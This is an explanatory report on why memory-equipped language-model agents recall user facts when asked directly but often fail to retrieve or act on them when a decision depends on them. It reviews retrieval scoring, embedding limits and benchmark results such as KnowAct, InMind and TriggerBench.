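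### Scores that count more than resemblance

Cosine similarity is often only part of the score. A common design goes back to *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which a language model played 25 characters in a simulated small town. Each character had a growing list of observations, and the software ranked them by

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six simulated days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory. In the experiment, it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The software rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1, and the experimenters set all three weights α to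 1.

Only relevance depends on the request, so recency and importance make different contexts more likely to load the same memories. In the Harrow example, suppose that importance ratings in the store run from 1 to 10, that the lowest similarity to the buying request is 0.11, and that all the notes are equally recent. If the model rated the late deliveries 8 and the other three notes in the table 4, the late deliveries would score 1.36, the price 1.33 and the stock 1.25, so the software would load the late deliveries even with *k* = 2. This depends on the model having given the late deliveries a high rating when it wrote the note, before the buying request made them relevant.

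Sheverev and colleagues say that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, and that nearly all later work refines or replaces one of its parts. They list Mem0 among the systems that rank by all three quantities, but *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) describes Mem0 as searching by embedding similarity. It therefore isn't entirely clear how much of the original formula is still used in practice.

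Many systems now add keyword search to similarity search, because it finds exact names and numbers that embeddings tend not to distinguish. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls the combination a robust default because the two methods fail on different searches, and on one of Sheverev and colleagues' tests it raised scores more than any other change. Zep, which is built on Graphiti, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true. A-MEM finds the nearest notes and then follows their links to others, so a link between Harrow's price and its delivery record could bring in the missing note. In Letta, the model writes its own searches. But even these systems start from the request, or from a query that the model writes in response to it.

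### How far the wording of a request matters

In ordinary document search, rewording a question can change which passages the system retrieves. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) took questions from six standard collections, had a language model reword each one without changing what it asked, and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for every version. It measured overlap by dividing the number of passages two versions shared by the number of different passages they retrieved between them, so two sets of five with three in common score 43 per cent. The average overlap ranged from 27 to 52 per cent.

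Requests with different purposes probably retrieve fewer of the same memories. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search must select relevant memories before the model sees them, although only the model could recognise an unobvious connection. In the paper's tests, the needed fact reached the prompt for at most 12 per cent of requests that depended on it without mentioning it.

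It might seem that embeddings are simply too crude to bring together a price and a delivery record. There is a mathematical limit of this kind, described by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose a store holds *n* entries, and for every possible set of *k* entries there should be some request that returns exactly that set. Suppose also that the chosen entries must beat all the rest by at least 2γ in cosine similarity. Then the number *d* of numbers in each embedding must satisfy

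*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* entries. With γ = 0.1, a store of 10,000 entries and *k* = 10, the bound is only 33. Weller and colleagues also looked for the practical limit by adjusting the embeddings directly until every pair of entries was retrievable. Extrapolating from small stores, they estimate that embeddings of 512 numbers would run out of room at about 500,000 entries.

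Few personal stores are that big, but real embedding models do much worse than this best case. Weller and colleagues found that even leading models failed on questions as simple as who likes apples. Still, for a purchasing agent with a few hundred notes, the more likely problem is a request with no mention of lateness. Searching for "Which cheap supplier delivers on time?" might well have retrieved both notes.

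### Agents that follow what they retrieve

Which records an agent retrieves matters little if it ignores them. Xiong and colleagues studied whether agents follow the records they retrieve, using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each stored record pairs a past task with what the agent did. For a new task, the software finds the records of the most similar past tasks (four for EHRAgent, one for AgentDriver and three for CIC-IoT Agent) and puts them in the prompt as examples.

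The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They found it in all three agents, and again when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

Similar driving scenes call for similar driving, so this correlation would appear even if the agent never looked at its memory. Another of their tests is more convincing. They kept the tasks that AgentDriver retrieved but replaced its own stored paths with correct ones from the dataset, and it immediately did better. Only the stored outputs had changed, so the agent must have been following them.

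The effect builds up when the agent saves its own work. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to save, and the table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saved | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
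| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, because a bad record leads to a bad output, which is then saved as another bad record. The choice of rule for saving records changed EHRAgent's score by almost 26 points and CIC-IoT Agent's by just over three, so how much an agent depends on its memory varies considerably with the task.

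Some records had little influence even though their tasks looked similar. Deleting records that had repeatedly failed to help raised EHRAgent's score from 38.89 to 42.65. The version published in 2026 describes such records as work that seems correct but can be of limited use as an example, or even misleading.

All of these records are worked examples, whereas a note about late deliveries is a plain fact. Two experiments that erased memories are closer to that case, although their agents kept notes in files and did not search them by similarity. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world, writing down what they learned. One technique was to throw a rock hard enough to break it into new building blocks. When the experimenters deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers, the most that the starting blocks allow,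 instead of six. Its scores on three other goals didn't change.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used a stricter design, copying a run at a single moment and changing only the saved memory. Success fell by 14.1 points on average with a blank memory and by 11.5 with one from a different task. These agents had been trained to use their memory files, so they may depend on them more than usual.

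Agents also follow bad memories. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave five models web-browsing tasks along with plausible but wrong advice from memory. The models followed the advice at their first step in 63 to 72 per cent of tasks. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 23.5 per cent of the tasks where it did so, compared with 49.0 per cent without the memory. These effects are probably near the high end, because Chen and colleagues wrote the advice by hand and chose tasks in which memory was known to make a difference. When they gave two of the models retrieved memories on 684 tasks they hadn't selected this way, average success changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

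The Wikipedia experiment tests the selection of passages and the model's use of them together. When every version of a question came with the same passages, agreement between the answers, as judged by a language model, rose from 48.2 to 69.7 per cent on the most affected collection and from 77.8 to 88.5 per cent on an easier one. Different retrievals therefore caused part of the disagreement. The rest came from the model, which responded differently to different wordings even when the passages were the same.

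### Conflict checks compare entries, not answers

If the purchasing agent says 0.9 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, the model retains neither answer. Many memory systems check for conflicts, but only among stored entries, and often only among similar ones. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system that compares each new entry with stored entries above a set cosine similarity. A language model decides whether the two are compatible, contradictory or overlapping, and an older entry that contradicts a newer one loses strength. *AutoViewMem* (2026) cleans up its store between conversations, but it considers merging two entries only if a chain of links, each with a similarity of at least 0.9, connects them. Entries about Harrow's price and its late deliveries are probably not similar enough for either system to compare them.

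*MindMemOS* (2026) comes closer to making the fourth premise false. The software runs a process called dreaming between conversations, in which it gathers the memories about one person or thing and looks for conflicts among them. In a test case, two memories conflicted about what the artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. The software archived the older one, and a later search returned only the newer.

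This would bring all the notes about Harrow together, but it would find nothing to correct, because Harrow is in fact cheap, well stocked and often late. The conflict is between two estimates the agent made while answering, and a check on the store covers those only if the agent saved them. If it did save "Harrow should deliver by Friday", a check like FadeMem's might well match that note against the ones about late deliveries. It might also miss the conflict, and then the next buying request would retrieve the optimistic note.

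A note that combines the facts would help more. The characters in *Generative Agents* produced such notes, called reflections, two or three times a day. The model read the 100 latest memories, thought of questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each question and wrote down its conclusions. Without reflections, a character called Maria couldn't say what her friend Wolfgang might like for his birthday, despite many conversations with him, but with them she suggested books on composing music. A note such as "Harrow is cheap but usually late" would resemble both of the purchasing agent's requests and would probably end the disagreement.

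Models can also reconcile entries that arrive in the same prompt. *BeliefShift* (2026) reports that models noticed contradictions in users' opinions more often when given the five most relevant past sessions. But in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an outdated memory could sway the answer even when the model had recognised the newer one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that some differences ought to stay, because two apparently contradictory facts can each be right in its own context. For example, Harrow might be late with road deliveries but on time when someone collects the order.

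### The same pattern in human recall

What people remember depends on the cue, as Norby's example of the capital of Oregon shows. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's 1973 principle of encoding specificity holds that a cue works to the extent that it matches what a person stored with the memory. In their experiments, people studied pairs such as "train" and "black". When later asked what "white" brought to mind, they often produced "black" but failed to recognise it as a word they had studied. They could recall it when given "train".

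Some economists now use this kind of recall to explain beliefs. *Memory and Probability* (2023), by Pedro Bordalo and his co-authors, models people as judging how likely something is by how easily matching experiences come to mind. Similar experiences come to mind first and crowd out others that matter just as much, so the way someone describes a possibility can change how probable it seems. In much the same way, the purchasing agent retrieves only two notes, and the closest matches can keep out others that are just as important.

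In *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions* (2024), Jessica Wachter and Michael Kahana add that a memory brings back the mental context in which it was formed, and that this context then cues further memories. They use the idea to explain why early experiences continue to influence people's investments. A single similarity search doesn't use what it retrieves to find further memories. Thinking of Harrow's price may remind a buyer of the last order, and then of how long it took to arrive, but the software returns only its two notes.

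### Where the effect is smaller

The same model answers in every context, so the many beliefs stored in its weights are common to all of them. The purchasing agent knows in both conversations what a bracket is and why a missed deadline matters. In the Wikipedia experiment, differently worded versions of the same trivia question shared only about a third of their passages, yet the answers agreed 77.8 per cent of the time. Part of the reason may be that Wikipedia states the same facts in more than one place, but many of the answers were probably also in the model's weights already. No model learned Harrow's delivery record in training, so fragmentation should occur mainly in private facts about particular people, firms and projects.

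Overlap between retrievals further reduces the effect. The agent's beliefs differ between two contexts only if the notes that differ are relevant to the question. For example, the purchasing agent can load entirely different notes about bolts and paint without changing its opinion of Harrow.

A missing fact does not by itself create a contradiction. When the agent read about price and stock, its prompt contained no claim that Harrow was punctual. The agent assumed what is usually true of suppliers and gave a definite estimate that conflicts with the one it gives elsewhere. It could instead have said that it had no delivery record. Tom, a character in *Generative Agents*, did roughly that. The software had retrieved his plan to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but not his memory of hearing about the party. When asked about it, he replied that he wasn't sure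 there was a party, but that he did need to talk to Isabella there if it was happening.

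## Telling fragmented belief apart from forgetting and from failure to use a memory

A menu with satay on it doesn't by itself show that the assistant's beliefs are fragmented. The assistant would have made the same mistake if the software had never saved the allergy note, or if the note had been in the prompt and the model had overlooked it. When an agent seems to ignore something its user told it, there are at least seven possible explanations:

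- The software never stored the fact. Perhaps the woman mentioned peanuts in passing, and the model that extracts facts from conversations left them out.
- The software stored the fact and later lost it, because an update deleted the note or a summary dropped the part that mattered.
- The fact is in the store, but the software doesn't retrieve it for this request. This is fragmented belief if the agent does act on the fact in some other context.
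- The fact is in the prompt and the model doesn't act on it, which is a use failure.
- The model lacks the knowledge that makes the fact relevant. It may have read the allergy note without knowing that satay sauce contains peanuts.
- The model's answers vary at random, and this was a bad one.
- The answers ought to differ. If the woman is planning a party that she won't attend, her allergy needn't keep peanuts off the menu.

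Three tests separate most of these cases. The experimenter can ask a direct question in a separate conversation, so that the answer doesn't end up in the prompt for the menu. They can also check whether that prompt contains the note and, as a control, add the note to the prompt and ask for the menu again.

| Explanation | "What am I allergic to?" | Note in the menu prompt | Menu after adding the note |
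|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored, or lost | Wrong answer | No | Safe |
| Not retrieved for the menu | Right answer | No | Safe |
| Use failure | Right answer | Yes | Still has peanuts |
| Missing knowledge | Right answer | Yes or no | Still has peanuts |

Old copies of the store show whether the software lost the note or never had it. Asking the model whether satay contains peanuts helps show whether it lacked that knowledge or failed to use the note. A model may notice a note that stands alone but overlook the same note among 20 others, so when testers put the note in the prompt themselves, it is fairer to have it replace the lowest-ranked note that the software retrieved.

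### Chance, and good reasons to differ

Chance matters most when an experiment runs each request only once. Suppose an agent answers correctly 90 per cent of the time in both contexts. In single runs, it will still pass the direct question and fail the menu in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of cases. Repeating each request and comparing the success rates avoids mistaking these chance results for a real difference between the contexts.

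Even a few repeated runs may not be enough to show that memory caused a failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looks at tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory and then failed with memory. A language model compared the failed runs with the successful ones and traced 52 per cent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. It found no link to memory in the rest.

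One can check whether two answers should differ by putting all the relevant facts in both prompts. If the answers still differ, and someone who knew all the facts would accept both, the difference is justified. Some of the failures in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* occurred because the agent applied valid memories where they didn't belong, so a test that rewards every use of a memory will sometimes reward a mistake.

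### Facts that never reach the store intact

*MemFail*, a set of tests by Garg and colleagues, attributes each error to the first stage that failed. For each memory that a question requires, a language model checks in order whether any trace of it is in the store, whether the critical details survived, whether the search returned it, and whether the answering model used it. On examples that people also graded, the model's classification matched theirs for 98.4 per cent of errors.

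In one case, a system read that Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher. It stored that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker. A direct question about Thorne's hobby would not have revealed that the threshold was missing, so testers have to ask directly about the detail that matters.

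All four systems lost conditions like Thorne's when the text spread them over several sentences. Mem0 failed to store many details from the longest texts. When a question needed several separate preferences, such as every kind of hat a user wears, most systems failed to retrieve them all. Garg and colleagues also tested a store that keeps every conversation word for word, so nothing is lost in storage or summarising. It did best on questions about conditions and worst on questions that required gathering scattered facts. The answering model rarely failed to use a memory it had received, but most of the questions asked fairly directly for what was in the store.

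### KnowAct: recalling a preference and acting on it

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) paired a direct question with an indirect request about the same fact. Its opening example is very close to the woman's case. A user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy, and the chatbot stores the allergy. In a later session, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

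Feng and colleagues' benchmark, KnowAct, covers 1,000 preferences of 50 fictional users, where "preference" includes medical conditions and emotional troubles. Each preference appears in only one short conversation among about 80. Feng and colleagues made three versions of that conversation, in which the user states the preference outright, mentions it in passing, or only implies it. They tested 16 systems on all three.

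The Know test is a question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test is a request that the preference should affect, such as one for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. Each test runs in its own session, and GPT-5 judges the answers. To pass the Act test, an answer must reflect the preference better than one from the same model without memory. Models with no memory passed fewer than 3 per cent of the Know tests, so passing one is good evidence of recall.

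The utilization rate is the share of recalled preferences that the agent also acts on:

Utilization rate = *N*(Know pass, Act pass) / [*N*(Know pass, Act pass) + *N*(Know pass, Act fail)]

| System | Know tests passed when the user stated the preference outright (%) | Utilization rate, average of the three versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0 | 32.1 |
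| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5 | 57.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 99.3 | about two thirds |
| GPT-4o-mini with keyword search | 86.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7 | 54.6 |

GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16.3 to 54.6 per cent when it was given Mem0's memories instead of the full history. Keyword search hardly helped, so a memory system alone isn't enough. The two rates cover different sets of preferences, because Mem0 also improved recall.

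Act test results are harder to interpret than Know test results. The Zep system recalled only 2.3 per cent of the preferences that users had mentioned in passing, yet it passed 10.8 per cent of the Act tests for them. An agent may therefore pass roughly a tenth of the Act tests through luck or lenient judging, without recalling the preference. An agent also gets no credit for ignoring a preference with good reason.

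Feng and colleagues conclude that agents make least use of health and therapy preferences, where mistakes matter most, but this is true of Mem0 and not of Claude. Mem0 used 44.8 per cent of the health preferences it recalled and 58.4 per cent of neutral ones, such as a liking for quiet mornings with tea. Claude used 71.3 per cent of the health preferences and 57.1 per cent of the neutral ones. A stronger model may be better at recognising which preferences it can safely ignore.

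### When nothing has to be retrieved

Four of the systems read the user's entire history, about 30,000 tokens, every time, with no retrieval step and no summary that could have dropped details. GPT-4o still acted on only 37.9 per cent of the preferences that users had stated outright and that it could recall. Failed retrieval can't be the only reason agents fail to act on what they know. Chance is also a poor explanation, since it wouldn't consistently favour the Know test by such a wide margin.

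GPT-4o had the same text about the pollen allergy in its prompt under both conditions but used it under only one. This is a use failure, not fragmented belief, so a better search would not fix it. An access table would still show the allergy under only one condition, as it would for fragmented belief.

GPT-4o-mini did better when given Mem0's selection than when given everything, probably because Mem0's short statements of fact are easier to act on than a remark in a long transcript. Selective retrieval can therefore prevent some failures to use a memory, even though it also hides some facts from the model.

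Feng and colleagues then examined all 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first added the original conversation to the prompt. If the agent still failed, they added a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Fixed by the conversation (%) | Fixed only by the plain statement (%) | Not fixed (%) |
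|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7 | 34.8 | 16.5 |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3 | 69.6 | 19.0 |
| Only implied | 281 | 24.9 | 60.9 | 14.2 |
| All | 722 | 30.7 | 53.0 | 16.2 |

They call these three outcomes failures of retrieval, comprehension and application. Of the preferences that users stated outright and the agent could recall, about one in seven fit the pattern of fragmented belief by this count, because the agent knew them when asked and acted on them once they were in the prompt.

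The true figure could be higher or lower, because the experiment didn't check what Mem0 had originally put in the prompt. Mem0 retrieves short facts, not conversations, and the agent had just answered a direct question correctly, so the store often held something close to the plain statement. In some of the "comprehension" cases, Mem0 may not have retrieved that fact for the Act test, which would make the true figure higher. It would be lower if the full conversation sometimes worked where Mem0's shorter version, already in the prompt, had not. Inspecting the prompts would show whether either error occurred.

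### An audit of the prompts themselves

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, did inspect the prompts. They built MindMem, a memory system for role-playing characters. Its small trained model reads notes about the user, the character and their relationship, infers what the user may need, and chooses which memories to retrieve. The test had 511 direct questions and 310 situations in which a good reply depends on shared history that the user doesn't mention.

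MindMem failed 127 of the situations. Jia and colleagues compared 100 failed replies with the exact prompts behind them. In 36 cases, the memory was in the store but not in the prompt (a recall miss), and in 64 it was in the prompt but the reply didn't reflect it (a use failure). They didn't investigate what caused the recall misses.

A control supports the high count of use failures. When the experimenters put the right memories straight into the prompt, the model answered 96.67 per cent of the direct questions but handled only 50.65 per cent of the situations, and only 20 per cent of those that depended on a user's preferences. Many of the 36 recall misses would therefore probably have been failures even with a perfect search.

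MindMem scored 59.03 per cent, better than this control, even though its retrieval was imperfect. The small model also passes on its interpretation of what the user currently needs. In one example, a user who is feeling low once wanted to be left alone when upset, but has recently been anxious about a job interview. MindMem connects the low mood to the interview and suggests gently asking about it. This fits the idea that models often have the relevant fact but fail to connect it to the current situation.

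However, such replies are hard to judge. The language model that scored them agreed with a panel of people 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent on direct questions. MindMem also differs greatly from ordinary similarity retrieval. When 16 memories were chosen by similarity, without the small model's help, success fell to 29.68 per cent, and an audit of that version would probably have found a larger share of recall misses.

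### A study that mostly blames retrieval

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, reached nearly the opposite result. Using GPT-5-mini, they tested all nine combinations of three ways of storing memories and three ways of searching them on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. The store held raw pieces of conversation, extracted facts or summaries. The search used embeddings, keywords, or a combination of the two in which a language model chose the best five results.

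The search method affected accuracy more than the way memories were written. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent with keywords, 73.4 with embeddings and 77.2 with the combined search. Yuan and colleagues report that the way of writing made a difference of 3 to 8 points, although in their keyword results the gap between extracted facts and summaries is 13 points. Raw conversation, which needs no preparation, did best with embeddings and with the combined search.

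They attributed failures on 11 to 46 per cent of all questions to retrieval, and on only 4 to 8 per cent to how the model used what it retrieved. Better search sharply reduced the retrieval failures but barely changed the failures in use.

### Why the studies apportion the blame differently

| Source | What the agent had to do | Share of failures blamed on retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Answer questions about past conversations | 61–91 |
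| Jia and colleagues | Reply in situations that call for shared history | 36 |
| Feng and colleagues | Act on a preference it could recall | 31 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the requests. Once the right passage is in the prompt, the model can answer a direct question mostly by reading, so most of the remaining errors come from the search or the store. The model has much more to work out when a situation calls for shared history. MindMem's trained retrieval also removes some of the errors that an ordinary search would make. But errors on indirect requests don't always come mainly from the model. In *Keep It InMind*, the needed fact seldom reached the prompt.

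The studies also define retrieval failure differently. Yuan and colleagues include cases in which the stored text lacked the necessary detail, which Garg and colleagues would count as faults of storage or summarising. But Yuan and colleagues classify a failure as one of use, rather than retrieval, whenever at least one relevant memory was in the prompt, even if the question needed two. Jia and colleagues count a retrieval failure only when the memory was in the store.

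An even looser test of retrieval can make search failures look rare. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations and reports that when systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times more often than it was missing. It counted evidence as retrievable if a separate embedding search could find the right conversation. The failing system may not have found that conversation itself, so the result is good evidence that the information could be found, but weaker evidence that the model read it and ignored it.

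Agents sometimes fail to use a remembered fact even when it is in the prompt. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund of an amount agreed in an earlier session. In 55 tasks, the search put the correct, most recent value in the prompt, and the agents acted on it in 30 of them. Outdated values were often in the prompt too, so some agents may have picked one of those rather than ignored their memory. The automatic check also missed some values that agents had used in a different format, so the true number is probably a little above 30.

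Whether errors occur despite successful retrieval also depends on the memory system. In *MemSyco-Bench*, 61 to 62 per cent of errors by Mem0, A-MEM and LightMem came after the relevant memory had been retrieved, but the systems differed greatly on individual tasks. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, 74.1 per cent of A-MEM's results were wrong answers despite successful retrieval, while 95.7 per cent of LightMem's were wrong answers after the search had missed the memory.

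## Facts recalled on request but missing when a decision needs them

Similarity retrieval should do worst on indirect requests that share no wording with the fact they depend on. In *Keep It InMind*, Li and colleagues built the InMind benchmark entirely from such requests. The benchmark is the closest test so far of the claim that selective retrieval fragments an agent's beliefs.

In one task, a user says "I have a tree nut allergy" and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour. A memory system called xMemory recalled the allergy when asked about it directly, and added that trail mix had given the user hives. When asked for the recipe, it gave one with 110 grams of almond flour and didn't mention the allergy. It did suggest a mango filling to suit the user's "mango obsession", so it had apparently retrieved a note about the user, but not the one about the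 allergy. When the same model, GPT-5-mini, had the allergy in its prompt, it warned against almond flour and offered a recipe for nut-free meringue biscuits.

### The retrieval hypothesis

An agent that answers from retrieved entries relies on what Li and colleagues call the retrieval hypothesis. Let *M* be the memory store, *q* the request, and *θ* everything a developer can adjust about the search, such as the embedding model and the scoring rule. The hypothesis holds that if the agent needs a memory *m* to answer *q*, then for some suitable *θ*

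*m* ∈ Retrieve(*M*; *q*, *θ*)

Li and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is false if the search can use only efficient similarity calculations. Without that limit, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the search could have a language model read every entry each time. They exclude this method because search is worthwhile only when it takes little computation.

Their counterexamples are what they call implicit associations. A memory and a request form one when they meet three conditions:

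1. The agent needs the memory to answer the request safely, correctly or appropriately.
2. The two texts are far apart by common measures of wording, embedding or topic.
3. Some piece of background knowledge connects them.

Suppose a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but neither the note about the cat nor the question mentions poison. In another task, a user with a pending application for US residence plans a trip to Canada, which can jeopardise the application. In a third, the parent of a two-year-old wants to make corn kernels tastier, but whole kernels can choke a toddler.

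### Building the tasks

Li and colleagues took the connections from public documents, including food-allergy guidance, drug labels, workplace safety rules and product recalls. Using documents let them include connections that a language model might not come up with unprompted. They sampled 3,380 passages, with a mix of topics chosen to match an Anthropic analysis of 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Language models turned the passages into 1,000 candidate tasks. Each task has a personal fact, a direct question about it, an indirect request whose answer the fact should change, and an explanation of the connection.

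They then discarded 700 candidates whose fact and request were too similar in wording or in embedding. A language model removed facts that contradicted the user's history, such as owning a cat when the user had said they had no pets. Human experts checked that each connection was true and made a real difference to the answer. This left 113 tasks, and experts added 12 of their own. When Li and colleagues measured similarity again with an embedding model they hadn't used as a filter, the needed facts were no closer to the requests than unrelated entries.

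All the tasks use the same history of 47 conversations. The experimenters add the fact at the end of the ninth, run the remaining 38, and then give the system the direct question and the indirect request separately. GPT-5-mini writes the answers. It also judges whether the fact was in the prompt, without seeing the answer, and whether the answer applied the fact.

### What the systems recalled and what they used

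The table gives the results with the larger of two embedding models. A-RAG is an agent that runs its own searches, HippoRAG 2 searches a graph, and MemoryOS combines retrieval with a user profile.

| System | Direct questions answered (%) | Fact in the prompt for the indirect request (%) | Fact applied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
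| A-MEM | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| One always-loaded file | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |
| Fact placed in the prompt | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |

With only 125 tasks, differences of a few points between systems may be due to chance. The gap between all the retrieval systems and the model that had the fact in its prompt is far too large to be due to chance.

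The design also allows an estimate of how many failures are cases of fragmented belief. A-MEM answered all 125 direct questions, but the fact was in its prompt for only 15 of the indirect requests. The model failed 20 tasks even when given the fact. So in at least 90 tasks, or 72 per cent, A-MEM could recall the fact when asked but did not retrieve it when the decision depended on it, although the model could have applied it. An expert audit found that the judge had been too generous about roughly one direct answer in ten. After allowing for this, about three fifths of the tasks would still fit the pattern.

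A-MEM's perfect recall is weak evidence of how well it writes memories, because the experimenters added the raw fact to a store they had built in advance. Mem0 had to extract the fact from the conversation, which may be why it answered fewer direct questions. This doesn't affect the contrast between the two kinds of request, since the store searched contained the fact in both cases.

Plain retrieval applied the fact more often than it found it because a model can warn anyone who asks about macarons that they contain almonds, without knowing about an allergy. The judge was supposed to give credit only when the fact was in the prompt, but experts who reviewed 100 of these verdicts disagreed with 15, all of them too generous. When Li and colleagues scored the answers alone, giving credit for a suitable warning whatever its source, the six memory systems scored between 18.4 and 29.6 per cent,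 compared with 85.6 per cent for the model with the fact in its prompt. General warnings therefore protect some users whose allergies the agent has failed to retrieve, but they leave most of the gap in scores.

### A file that the model always reads

If search causes the failure, removing it should help. Li and colleagues tested this with a single text file of at most 200 lines, without embeddings or search. GPT-5-mini rewrote the file after every conversation, and the software put the whole file in the prompt for every request. With this memory, the agent applied the fact in 68.8 per cent of tasks, about 15 points lower than when the fact was placed in the prompt by hand.

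The model was instructed to keep a fact in the file only if it would change the assistant's advice or if forgetting it would upset or harm the user. This suited the test well, because nearly all of InMind's facts are of this sort. The history was also short enough for the important facts to fit, but after several years of conversations they might not all fit.

MemoryOS also puts a user profile and a list of known facts in every prompt, but the prompt contained the needed fact for only 7.2 per cent of indirect requests. It promotes memories whose "heat" score passes a threshold, and that score doesn't measure whether an allergy mentioned once will matter for a recipe. Li and colleagues conclude that the unsolved problem is routing, or deciding which memories the model should always see.

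That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison with MemoryOS also changed which model managed the memories. MemoryOS used GPT-4o-mini, while a newer model, GPT-5-mini, maintained the file. Some of the 54-point difference may come from the newer model being better at recording information.

### How often ordinary requests are this difficult

Li and colleagues excluded every task from InMind that similarity search might easily have solved, so its failure rates don't represent everyday use. In KnowAct, by comparison, failed retrieval explained less than a third of the failures to act on a recalled preference.

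Groff (2026) roughly estimates how common the difficult cases are in *Memory That Looks Forward*. A language model wrote 48 dialogues in which a user mentions a commitment and later says something that makes it relevant. Nobody checked how similar the two remarks were until the dialogues were finished. The commitment ranked in the bottom half of the earlier turns for similarity to the later remark in 17 per cent of the first batch and 29 per cent of the second. Groff concludes that similarity is usually enough to retrieve the commitment.

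Groff's other results are less reassuring. Each dialogue included two requests for which the commitment mattered, and similarity search missed it in more than half of these requests overall. It put the commitment in the top five for 55.4 per cent of the 74 easier requests and for none of the 22 harder ones. The dialogues were artificial and the embedding model was small, so this is weak evidence about real users, but it shows that a top-*k* search can leave out a memory that isn't among the least similar entries in the store.

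### Agents that warn too often

InMind rewards suitable warnings and doesn't penalise needless ones, so an agent could score well by mentioning every known health problem in every answer. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both missed and needless reminders. Its 1,265 tasks test prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something at the right moment. For example, a user mentions that their cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says that they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello. In a control version, the driver has already reminded them, so the assistant should not mention it. Another version adds an unrelated request to the final message, such as one for a restaurant recommendation.

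The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4.1 handled correctly with different kinds of memory. The last row gives the result for a simplified copy of the Letta system, which keeps a short set of notes in every prompt and searches for the rest.

| Memory | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, other request added | No reminder needed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
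| Similarity retrieval | 68.9 | 27.9 | 62.6 | 51.6 |
| Mem0 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| A-MEM | 51.0 | 23.0 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| Always-loaded notes and retrieval | 75.2 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 62.3 |

The always-loaded notes helped most when the user's message also contained another request. But the assistant gave needless reminders in 45 per cent of the control tasks when it had these notes, and in 23 per cent when it read the whole conversation. The file in InMind's test may have caused needless warnings too, but its score would not reflect them.

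Retrieval did much better here than on InMind, largely because there was less to search. The conversations averaged about 16 turns, and the software retrieved six. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations to 40,000 tokens, the score for similarity retrieval fell from 51.6 to 38.3 per cent.

### Whether a better search would be enough

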